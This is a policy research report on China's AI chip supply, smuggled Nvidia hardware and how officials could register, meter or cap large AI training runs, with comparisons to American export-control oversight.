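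STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, cited several industry sources in reporting on 3 November 2026 that DeepSeek would train V5 on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The Information had reported the plan first. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main hardware and expects full training in 2027. Later in November, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. Both accounts could be right if the training so far consists of smaller trial runs.

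Huawei's chips have a mixed record in training. DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train a successor to R1 on them failed. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that Huawei said its chips did some of the training for V4. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the Shenzhen government announced in June 2026 that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained the model. Post-training refines a model after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. A cluster of that size could do about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a fortieth of a frontier run. Feng (2026) writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers do well in inference but still struggle with training.

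V5 would be DeepSeek's first major model pre-trained on Ascend. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 65,000 Ascend 950DTs at 40% utilisation, or 87,000 at 30%, a more cautious assumption for new hardware. Huawei says one Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link up to 8,192 of these chips, so 65,000 would fill eight. But the system Huawei showed in July had only 1,024 accelerators. DeepSeek would need 64 of those, and synchronising 64 separate systems is much harder than synchronising eight.

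The Huawei chips Liang described to investors would supply less than a third of the computing power for such a run. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) links to a September report that DeepSeek bought 160,000 Huawei AI chips. If they are from the 950 series, they would equal more than 70,000 H100s, over three times the total compute Liang claimed. The purchase is plausible as an order for later delivery, but needs better confirmation.

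If DeepSeek's V5 succeeds mainly on Ascend chips, Huawei would have a record of the hardware used to train a leading model, and the state could ask for it. V5 might still fall well short of 10^26 FLOP, since the largest training run by any Chinese developer is estimated at a fifth of that. DeepSeek could also use Nvidia chips for the hardest stages. Huawei and DeepSeek would both benefit from presenting the model as a Huawei success, so officials would need DeepSeek's training logs as well as its announcement to find out how the model was trained.

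One success with Chinese chips would not lead the rest of the industry to switch to them. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on 950DT systems in 2027. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips "over the longer run", and that the American rule would probably delay Tencent's next models. Tencent evidently can't replace its foreign compute with Chinese chips yet.

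### Could officials limit training by withholding chips?

Officials who influence the supply of Ascend chips could in theory refuse them to a developer, or make delivery conditional on a declared use. This method would have several weaknesses, and there is no sign that officials have used it to limit training. So far they have intervened to help Huawei and spread scarce chips among favoured companies.

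**Chips already delivered.** Refusing a developer new chips doesn't affect the ones it already has. Huawei produced about 750,000 chips in 2025, by the Journal's figures, or 300,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents depending on the chip models. That is enough for 9 to 18 frontier clusters. Many of these chips are probably used for inference, but their owners could switch them to training without asking anybody.

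Owners have a reason to resell Ascend hardware when it is scarce and prices are rising. Super-nodes are hard to sell discreetly because a buyer would need to move cabinets of linked equipment and would probably want Huawei's engineers to reinstall them. Single servers are easier to sell discreetly, and renting is simpler still. A state-backed centre with spare Ascend capacity can lease it to a developer that officials refused an allocation, and Huawei's sales records would still list the centre as the buyer.

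Huawei and SMIC are both on American blacklists, and a detailed account of their production could help Washington find and sanction their suppliers, which explains why Huawei doesn't name its memory maker. Huawei has less reason to hide such facts from Beijing, but it could resist a reporting system that passed the details to many agencies or to foreign inspectors. It also profits from selling to any developer who can pay, and customers might buy from a competitor if Huawei reported on their training.

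Officials can ration chips only while they are scarce. Nikkei's sources describe a target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years. If a quarter of those wafers went to accelerators, China could make about 4.8 million accelerators a year under the assumptions used above, provided it had enough memory. That is more than three times Huawei's plan for 2026. A developer whom officials had refused could then buy from another designer, a distributor or a second-hand seller. Beijing would lose much of its influence over buyers before it lost track of the chips, because the foundries and designers would still have their records.

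Exports would add another gap in what Beijing knows about Ascend computing power. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Beijing would have an export declaration for every Ascend server shipped there, but the foreign operator could rent the server back to a Chinese developer without telling Huawei or the Chinese government.

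## Why Beijing might tolerate smuggling, and what that costs later

Chinese customs could probably list most imported accelerators, but no such list is known to exist. Officials may never have needed one, or may prefer not to have one. Nobody in the Chinese government has publicly defended ignoring the smuggling, so the argument for doing so has to rely on outsiders' reports about officials' interests.

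### The argument for not looking

1. China's leading developers need more Nvidia chips than they can buy lawfully, and smuggled chips supply part of the shortfall.
2. An official list of smuggled chips could leak, or help American prosecutors find the owners and their suppliers.
3. Local governments gain from new data centres, whatever chips are inside.
4. Officials at every level therefore do better if nobody counts these chips closely.

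There is good evidence that developers need the chips. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, writes in *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* that Chinese AI chips are neither plentiful nor powerful enough for the country's leading model developers. It also quotes Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying that imports of advanced chips can ease the pressure on AI research. His association represents Nvidia's Chinese competitors, which makes his remark stronger evidence. On Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, so seizing them would badly hurt Chinese developers. But officials could count the chips without seizing them, so the developers' need does not explain why Beijing would avoid counting them.

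The state may avoid counting chips because it fears exposure. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, American sanctions often followed announcements of new Chinese supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Washington put the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on its trade blacklist. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The paper suggests that later chip controls may have made owners even more secretive, especially those with smuggled chips. The inference that the state avoids counting chips for the same reason is not in the paper.

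Chinese records reach American investigators. C4ADS, which gets most of its money from the US government according to Tom's Hardware, found its university buyers in Chinese government procurement notices. But anyone could read those notices, and a ministry could keep an internal list much more private.

Local governments' interests are easier to document. Officials in Xinjiang offered data-centre investors a 20% discount on electricity, according to Tom's Hardware. All the companies behind the 39 projects approved in Xinjiang and Qinghai stated in their investment plans that they aimed to acquire Nvidia chips, The Asia Business Daily reports. Some local governments are buyers themselves. In July 2025 a firm owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu, invited bids for 48 servers with 384 H200s, according to a press report carried by LexisNexis. American rules then barred the H200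 from China. The tender doesn't prove that the firm received the servers, but a county that owns the buyer has little reason to report the purchase.

It is harder to show that officials deliberately look away. Tom's Hardware says that the authorities often turn a blind eye to grey-market imports, but it cites only unnamed "multiple reports". The Financial Times described lax customs checks, but these were ordinary administration, since importing a correctly declared H100 broke no Chinese law.

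Officials who feared any inventory of chips would not have ordered the national survey of spring 2025, which asked for the number of chips and the share that were Chinese. Yet the fields named in Shanghai's notice did not include chip models or import papers, the two details most useful for identifying smuggled chips. Officials may have wanted deniability, or may only have wanted to measure the progress of Chinese chips.

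### Reasons to look

A company that can buy H100s from a trader has less need for Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that senior officials had concluded that Chinese chips matched the weakened models Nvidia made for China, and that the country aimed to triple its output of advanced semiconductors in 2026. MERICS also describes officials directing companies and data centres towards Huawei and Cambricon. For now, protecting demand for domestic chips is a weak reason to pursue smugglers, because Huawei can't meet demand and a seized H100 might have no replacement. The reason will become stronger if Chinese output grows as planned.

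In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A working tracker would be most dangerous to the owner of a smuggled chip, because Washington could use it to find the chip. Officials who take the risk seriously should want to know which sites have foreign chips, especially those that do government work.

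The treasury loses tax on chips that enter without a declaration. In 2023 a Chinese student flew home from Singapore with six Nvidia cards in his luggage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. At $33,000 each, about the price per chip in the Kezhan shipment, six undeclared cards would have cost the state nearly $26,000 in value-added tax. If every smuggled chip in Epoch AI's central estimate had entered undeclared at that price, the loss would be about $2.8 billion, or around 1% of the planned 2-trillion-yuan data-centre programme. The true loss is lower because many chips arrived with declarations.

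Smuggling can weaken Beijing's control over strategic firms. The CAC could make ByteDance and Alibaba cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, but a company that buys from traders can escape such instructions. Reports differ on how many products the CAC's instruction covered. The Financial Times removed a reference to "all" Nvidia AI chips from its first story, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), but wrote three weeks later that the order covered all Nvidia products. Beijing's limits on legal sales may even help the traders. Nvidia said in August 2026 that it had sold only a small number of H200s to China because the Chinese government restricts the sales, according to AP's *China dismisses as a smear campaign claims of a spy plot* (2026).

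Customs inspections in autumn 2025 show that these reasons sometimes prevail. But officers first checked chips that complied with American rules, so protecting the market for Chinese chips and enforcing the CAC's guidance look like stronger motives than stopping smuggling.

### Ignorance, local knowledge and denial

It is hard to tell from outside whether a government doesn't know about smuggled chips or knows and won't say. In a third case, county or city officials know but central ministries do not. The table shows what an investigator would expect to find in each case.

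| Evidence | No official knows | Only local officials know | Beijing knows and denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local files that name banned chips | None | Yes | Probably |
| Ministry requests for the models and import papers of installed chips | None | None, or unanswered | Probably, in private |
| Central pressure on particular owners of smuggled chips | None | None | Possibly, in private |
| Answers to foreign questions | Vague | Vague | Vague or false |

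The Xinjiang approvals show that some officials knew at least something about the plans, and the loan from a city-owned leasing company in Shanghai shows that at least one arm of local government knew about actual hardware. The central government is not known to have requested the models and import papers of installed chips, but the reported checks on past declarations show that customs knew about smuggling in general. What Beijing knows about particular clusters remains uncertain.

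One allegation, if true, would put part of the central state much closer to the trade. The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recruited Alice Huang of Megaspeed, according to ANI's *Smear campaign against China* (2026). The information reportedly came from electronic surveillance and went into a classified memo, so outsiders can't check it. Even if she was recruited, she might have told the ministry about Nvidia but not about where the chips went, and the ministry might not have shared her information with the NDRC or MIIT.

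### What officials say about smuggling

The foreign ministry avoids discussing the facts of individual cases in public. When reporters asked in July 2025 about Nvidia's plan to resume H20 sales, spokesman Lin Jian said the ministry generally does not comment on companies' behaviour, according to Global Times' *China opposes blockade and suppression* (2025). On 12 November 2026, a reporter asked about Northwestern Polytechnical University, which had reportedly bought several H200s. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied, "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned," according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*.

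The ministry gave almost the same answer on 3 December. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had just testified before two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to one member, Gregory Meeks, this was Huang's first admission that smugglers had got the company's chips into China. The ministry said it was not aware of the "specific details", according to Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’*.

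A spokeswoman may well not know what a university has bought. But Northwestern Polytechnical answers to MIIT, which runs China's compute surveys and could easily find out by asking. If officials still claimed not to know months later, that claim would be much less plausible.

The foreign ministry flatly denied the spying allegation, calling it "groundless speculation, and a smear". The absence of a similar denial about smuggled chips is weak evidence that officials know about them, because spying is an accusation against the state and smuggling is mostly an accusation against companies. Beijing also has no need to say whether Chinese companies broke American chip controls, because it rejects their legal authority. The spokesman Guo Jiakun called the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s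 chip remarks*.

A better test would be for Washington to ask Beijing privately about a site whose contents Washington already knew. A correct answer would show that Beijing could find out, and a quick one would suggest that it already knew. A false answer could mean either that Beijing was lying or that local officials had misled the ministry. Internal documents or a Chinese court case over banned chips would be more informative, but outsiders can't count on either.

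### Why owners would hide from a registry

Tolerating smuggling becomes a problem for Beijing when it needs an accurate count of AI chips, either to enforce its own limit or to honour an agreement with another country. Owners who bought chips off the books would then have to identify themselves to a government that might share the information.

Owners of smuggled chips have reason to fear American penalties. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of US smuggling cases, and Washington has already blacklisted Megaspeed. American export rules also forbid people to use, resell or service goods they know were exported illegally. A signed declaration of smuggled H100s could therefore serve as evidence against the owner, and an attached invoice would name the supplier.

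Suppose a company owns 4,000 smuggled H100s, worth about $132 million, and being blacklisted by the US would cost it $300 million in foreign business. If it sees a 10% chance that Washington will learn of the chips because it declared them to Beijing, declaring has an expected cost of $30 million. The maximum fine for a cloud company that fails to check its customers' identities is 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, so a fine of that size wouldn't justify declaring even if detection were certain. The threat of confiscation would justify it only if the company thought inspectors had more than a 23% chance of finding the chips.

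A small operator with no foreign business risks less by declaring, but its supplier may still object. A trader whose shipments depend on a broker in Malaysia will not want a Chinese ministry to have the broker's name.

Gaps in Beijing's knowledge could also be mistaken for cheating. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose a treaty under which the United States and China would limit AI training. They write that each country would need confidence that the other had neither overlooked clusters nor hidden them on purpose. If Beijing declared only its lawful chips and American intelligence then found a data hall full of smuggled ones, Beijing would struggle to prove that the omission was innocent, especially after years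 of declining to ask about smuggling.

### An amnesty for declared chips

An amnesty could give owners of smuggled chips a reason to come forward, but no Chinese agency is known to have proposed one. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that contains some of the necessary parts. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about two servers, would have to report them. Governments could buy the chips or let owners keep them in monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidised electricity. They could also buy broken chips to stop anyone repairing them for secret use. The compensation scheme offers money but not immunity from prosecution.

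A Chinese amnesty could work like this:

1. The government picks a cut-off date that has already passed and covers only accelerators that were in China by then.
2. For six months, owners report each chip's model, serial number, location and controller, without naming the supplier.
3. Customs and the tax authority waive penalties for past false declarations and collect any unpaid value-added tax without a surcharge.
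4. After six months, data centres may not host, rent out or repair unregistered accelerators, and officials may confiscate them.

Registering chips looks administratively manageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chip owners and locations, updated by sellers at each resale, as highly feasible in under a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests starting with a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. That would work well for Huawei's chips. But Nvidia's records of smuggled chips may stop at the first buyer in Singapore or Malaysia, so Beijing would depend much more on owners' honesty.

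The biggest obstacle is that Beijing can't grant immunity from American law. Many owners broke no Chinese rule, so a Chinese pardon would do little for them. Washington could promise not to use the declarations as evidence, but that would mean giving up cases against people who evaded its export controls, and Congress would probably object.

Beijing could instead keep the register secret, though a treaty would make this difficult. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, governments could share inventory data from the compensation scheme with international inspectors. Serial numbers are the most sensitive data, because Nvidia could match them to the original buyers and expose the smuggling routes. Replacing each number with a scrambled code wouldn't help much if everyone used the same method, since Nvidia could scramble its own list and look for matches. A secret key would prevent that,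 but foreign inspectors would then have to trust whoever held it.

An amnesty might also encourage more smuggling. Traders could backdate their paperwork to meet the cut-off, and buyers might expect another amnesty later. The amnesty would reward companies that ignored the 2025 guidance while those that obeyed it went without chips. Huawei would have reason to object, because registered Nvidia servers would be easier to finance, repair and resell.

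A registry that did not record how chips were imported would avoid some of these problems. That would be enough to protect owners of A100s, H800s and H20s, which companies could legally import at some point. But Washington has never allowed ordinary sales of H100s or Blackwells to China, so for those chips the model name alone suggests a breach. To protect their owners, the registry would have to omit the model and record only processing speed, as China's published totals already do.

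## Could Beijing meter or cap training?

Even with a complete register of chips, officials would not know what the chips compute. Suppose Beijing required companies to get permission before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure in MOFCOM's draft export rule. The cap would restrict nobody at first, because by the estimates ChinaTalk quoted, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached that size. To enforce it later, officials would have to find every site capable of such a run, measure what the chips there are doing, link the work to one model and stop it in time.

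### Finding the sites

A 90-day run at the cap needs about 32,500 H100s and 45 megawatts. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that outside observers can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, because sites that large need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. They cite a satellite-image classifier that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four sites of between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This is a single test, and a site that its owner deliberately hides could be harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

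Beijing has other ways to find large sites, including energy reviews, grid connections and the list behind the official count of 42 large clusters. A developer staying under 10 megawatts could run about 7,000 H100s and would need about 14 months to reach the training cap. With Nvidia's newer B200s, it would take about seven months on the same power.

### Measuring what the chips do

The easiest method is to require operators to report their chips, hours, model size and training tokens. Officials can check these figures against each other, as outsiders did with DeepSeek's V3, but a company that breaks the cap has a reason to falsify them. Inspectors can count chips and read serial numbers, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or serving a chatbot. Researchers have therefore looked for physical traces of training.

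Training leaves a trace in a building's electricity use, which rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. A chatbot service has no such shared rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large training run. The method needs at least two readings a second, but Xiamen's platform, the most detailed known in China, collects one an hour. Officials would therefore need new meters, which they could clamp onto a supply cable without relying on the operator.

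Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise the rhythm. Only one hid most of the five-minute periods, and it raised the compute needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%. Even with that disguise, a full day of readings was enough to detect at least 87% of the runs, with roughly one false alarm per thousand sites. But all the power data came from a mathematical model, and nobody has tried the software on a real cluster of this kind. Other repetitive jobs, such as running a finished model over a large batch of documents, could also trigger the software.

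There is stronger evidence for measurements taken closer to the chip, but it comes from a single H200. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current probe to the chip and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, they could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models new to their software. A regulator would struggle to fit such probes to 32,500 chips.

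Nvidia's chips also report their own power draw, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these readings, taken once a second, to identify training with 98.2% accuracy. The tests covered 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with at most eight data-centre chips used at a time. The method wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs as training, and its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs.

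These readings are more useful for monitoring cloud customers than hardware owners. A customer controls only its own programs, but an owner could switch off the readings or falsify them unless the chip itself prevented it.

| Method | What it establishes | Reported accuracy | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's report | Chips, hours, tokens | Depends on honesty | Usable now |
| Inspection | Number and type of chips | No published figure | Usable now |
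| Meter on the building | Whether a large job has a training rhythm | At least 96%, with 1% false alarms | Simulation only |
| Probe on the chip's power supply | Whether one chip is training | 97% | One H200 |
| Readings from the chip | Whether a few chips are training | 98.2%; 43–87% on the hardest disguises | Up to eight chips; needs protection against tampering |

The last three methods can show whether chips are training, but a cap depends on how much training they have done for one model. Chinese developers train lawfully all the time, so a meter would probably register training at many of the 42 large clusters. To estimate the amount, officials would need to know the utilisation as well as the number of chips and the length of the run. A 90-day run on 32,500 H100s uses 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.5 × 10^26 at 60%. Only the lower figure is lawful, and the meter can't show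 which is right.

Officials could settle the matter by auditing the developer's training logs and rerunning a sample of the work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the hardware instead of measuring FLOP. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include bans above 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Officials could enforce such a limit just by counting chips, but it would also catch companies that use their chips to serve customers.

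Another option is to restrict the links between chips, because large training runs need much faster connections than inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this promising and feasible with existing technology, but says it has numerous drawbacks. It estimates that the more effective methods, which rely on strong security, would take at least two years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could also become harder for a monitor to tell apart as their designs converge.

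### Linking the work to one model and stopping it

A cluster's operator may train several models in a quarter, and a developer may move one model between clusters, so officials would need to know which saved copy each job started from and which it produced. Only the developer's logs are likely to show this. The rule would also have to define a training run. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, release it, and later use the same amount again to improve it. Each stage would be below the cap, but the final model would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Officials could address this by counting all the compute used on a model, provided the developer's records were complete.

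The time available to intervene in a training run depends on the cluster's size. At 40% utilisation, 32,500 H100s complete about 8% of the run in a week and a third in a month. A cluster of 100,000 would finish in 29 days, before the second monthly report is due. Shanghai's computing survey ran once for the whole of 2024, and the CAC receives its filing after training has ended. Of the known Chinese systems, only Xiamen's daily reports arrive often enough to be useful.

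Stopping a run late may also achieve little. If officials halt it at 90%, the developer still has a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is lawful and probably almost as good. After the run ends, anyone with access can copy the model, which fits on an ordinary disk. Officials could have the grid company cut the power, but that would also stop every other service at the site. A permit system avoids these problems if the developer applies first, and a company as exposed as Alibaba would probably apply. Secret runs by less visible companies would be harder to prevent.

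### What officials could do with each kind of compute

The entries in this table are inferences from the records described in earlier sections and the tests above.

| Compute | What officials could know | What they could measure | Could they stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared Nvidia chips | First importer and number; usually the site | Whether chips are training, and the amount if they audit the logs | Yes, if they act early |
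| Smuggled chips | Large halls, from their electricity use; often not the chips or their owner | The same, once they have found the hall | Yes at a known site |
| Rented foreign chips | What the developer or its bank reports | Nothing directly; the foreign provider has the data | Only by putting pressure on the developer |
| Ascend chips | Buyer and number, from Huawei; usually the site | Probably the same as for Nvidia, but without published tests | Yes, if they act early |

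Smuggled chips are harder to find, but once found they can be metered like any others. An H100 smuggled through Malaysia draws power in the same pattern as a licensed one, so officials could enforce a cap at a known site without asking how the chips got there. Owners might accept power meters more readily than a register of serial numbers.

Officials have the least evidence that metering would work on Huawei's Ascend chips, for which they have the best sales records. The telemetry tests used only Nvidia chips, and the simulated power data assumed a rhythm of about one step a second. Training on Ascend should also produce a rhythm, because the chips still have to wait for each other, but its speed and strength could differ. Huawei could help the state test this on its own clusters.

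Beijing's strongest threat against developers who train on rented foreign chips is to keep the finished model off the Chinese market. That would work against a company that depends on Chinese users but would be much weaker against one that sells its model overseas or uses it only in-house. A Chinese cap that covered only domestic sites would also give developers a reason to train abroad, where the American limit on remote access would partly restrict their training.

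### The arithmetic of the gap

Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be enough for nearly nine simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The median estimate of 660,000 would be enough for 20, and the high estimate of 1.6 million for 49. These figures assume that all the chips are in large clusters with fast links and do nothing else.

The numbers change sharply with the threshold. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

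| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | Runs that 290,000 chips could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.45 MW | About 890 |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 4.5 MW | 89 |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 45 MW | Nearly 9 |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 455 MW | None |

A run at 10^25 would draw less than the 10 megawatts at which detection from outside becomes reliable, and in Inner Mongolia a county office would review the site. At 10^24, the company would file only a short declaration. Beijing could therefore enforce a cap of 10^26 with roughly the records it already collects, plus inspections and better meters, but to enforce a cap of 10^24 it would have to find individual server rooms.

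Most smuggled chips may not be in large clusters, since traders often sell them in lots of a few hundred. A company with 300 H100s would need about 27 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. One with 1,200, the average stock CNAS found per server listing, would need almost seven years. Supplying a single frontier run would take 27 such listings.

Larger deals weaken this reassurance, because flows on the scale alleged in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases could supply a few big buyers. One training run would need only 11% of the chips in the low estimate, if they were gathered in one place. Beijing would need to know how concentrated the chips are as well as how many there are, and no published estimate covers concentration.

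### Spreading a run over several sites

Developers can also combine chips without moving them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. If a Chinese developer split the 32,500 H100s evenly between two cities, each site would draw about 23 megawatts and do half the work. Officials could still find both sites, but each would appear well under the cap. Officials would have to add up each developer's compute across sites, which requires the local offices to share their files.

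Thousands of tiny sites would be much harder to find. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled developers who limit each site to the equivalent of 16 H100s and connect the sites over ordinary internet lines. In the simulation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware, equivalent to about 75,000 H100s. The same hardware in one building could finish the run in 39 days. The dispersed run could take up to two years, and its model would be only as good as one trained in a single cluster with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest Chinese runs so far.

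If training were dispersed on this scale, the low estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for fewer than four such runs instead of nearly nine, and each would produce a much weaker model. If the cap is meant to limit what models can do, the loss of quality would partly achieve that. The developer would also need thousands of premises and many people who kept quiet. Rahman recommends that regulators encourage whistleblowers, track chips and examine companies' accounts.

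The result depends on extrapolation, because nobody has published a training run of this size over so many small sites. Rahman says his assumptions are mostly pessimistic about how well the technique works at scale, and developers are still improving it. Larger sites would also lose less efficiency. A lower cap is much cheaper to evade. In the same simulation, the hardware for a dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $31 million. The strictest caps are therefore weak, because the sites are small to begin with and splitting them costs little.

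### Compute thresholds in Chinese proposals

A group of influential scholars in China supports regulating AI models by compute thresholds, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A draft AI law that Chinese scholars published in March 2024 would create a category of "critical AI" that includes foundation models reaching "a certain level" of compute, parameters and use (CSET's translation). The draft gives no numbers for these levels.

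Developers would have to keep logs of their work, the record an auditor of a cap would most need. They would also have to assess the security risks of critical AI at least once a year. But it is companies providing critical AI that must register, within seven working days of official notice that their model qualifies. The regulator then has 30 working days to process the registration or ask for more documents. A large cluster could complete a frontier run in that time. To enforce a cap, the law would have to require developers to apply before training and list the planned chips, dates and tokens.

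The model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences comes closer to that. Its later version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, keeps the permits for high-risk AI, and a future list could include training above 10^26 FLOP. Neither draft has legal effect, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

The number of applications would probably be manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models worldwide will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. If a quarter of them were Chinese, a ministry would have about 20 applications to examine over several years.

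## Does Washington see more than Beijing?

Any agreement with the United States to limit training would have to convince American officials, who have their own information about China's compute. Most of that information is about sales. They can find out what Nvidia sold and to whom, but they often lose track of a chip once its first buyer resells it. Chinese officials can enter any server hall in the country, but they need to know which ones to visit.

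### What American officials can draw on

Export licences are the most exact American record. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The figures come from files that a House committee chairman released. Tencent's total may combine several licences, because Reuters' sources had described a limit of 75,000 chips per customer, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

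The H200s also have to pass through the United States for inspection by a third party, Tom's Hardware reports, so American officials should know how many have left for China. That count could test the report that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. At $30,000 each, they would have cost $18 billion. But H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). That is under $1 billion. Nvidia sold another $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips to China in the next quarter. Together, those sums would buy about 110,000 chips at that price. Sales to distributors based elsewhere may explain some of the difference, or the 600,000 may include chips that Nvidia never delivered.

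Makers' sales ledgers cover far more chips than the licences do. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Server makers also have serial numbers. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports Bloomberg's finding that 22 Dell servers with H800 chips, bought by the Singapore company Aperia, ended up with Shanghai Longteng, which was founded by the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang. Bloomberg's reporters had documents filed with Chinese authorities and checked the serial numbers with someone who knew about Dell's sale. Aperia denies wrongdoing. American officials can demand Dell's ledger and Chinese officials can search the filings, but neither government can easily do both.

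Prosecutions produce invoices, messages and witnesses. The Trump administration has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a government statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. But this evidence arrives late, as in the Super Micro case, where the October 2026 guilty plea concerned servers bought in 2024 and 2025.

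Intelligence can be quicker, but outsiders can't check it, as with the claim that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images are easier to check and can reveal large data centres, but a picture of a roof and its cooling units doesn't show which chips are inside or who the tenant is.

Washington's newest source of information is foreign data centres. Under the November rule, those serving Chinese customers must identify their end users (The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). American companies can ship chips to Malaysia and four other countries without a licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

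### Where the American checks failed

In 2026 the Commerce Department cleared New Matrix to build H200s into servers in China. When New York Times reporters visited its listed address in a Beijing industrial park, they found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling, according to The Business Times. When Commerce approved the company, its address was a compound where thousands of companies register on paper. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that Washington blacklisted in 2024. Another approved assembler, Maginfra, also had a deserted office, and analysts believe the company is an offshoot of the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

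An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front, since a new assembler might use a contractor's factory. But both companies were approved to build servers for someone else, so even an accurate licence file may not show who ends up controlling the chips. The reporters traced New Matrix's owners through Chinese corporate records, which officials in Beijing can read in full.

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly Washington can act on a suspicion. In September 2024 American officials visited a Malaysian data centre run by the company's subsidiary Speedmatrix and saw chips still in their boxes, according to a New York Times report summarised by 聯合新聞網. They suspected the chips might go on to China but had no proof. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

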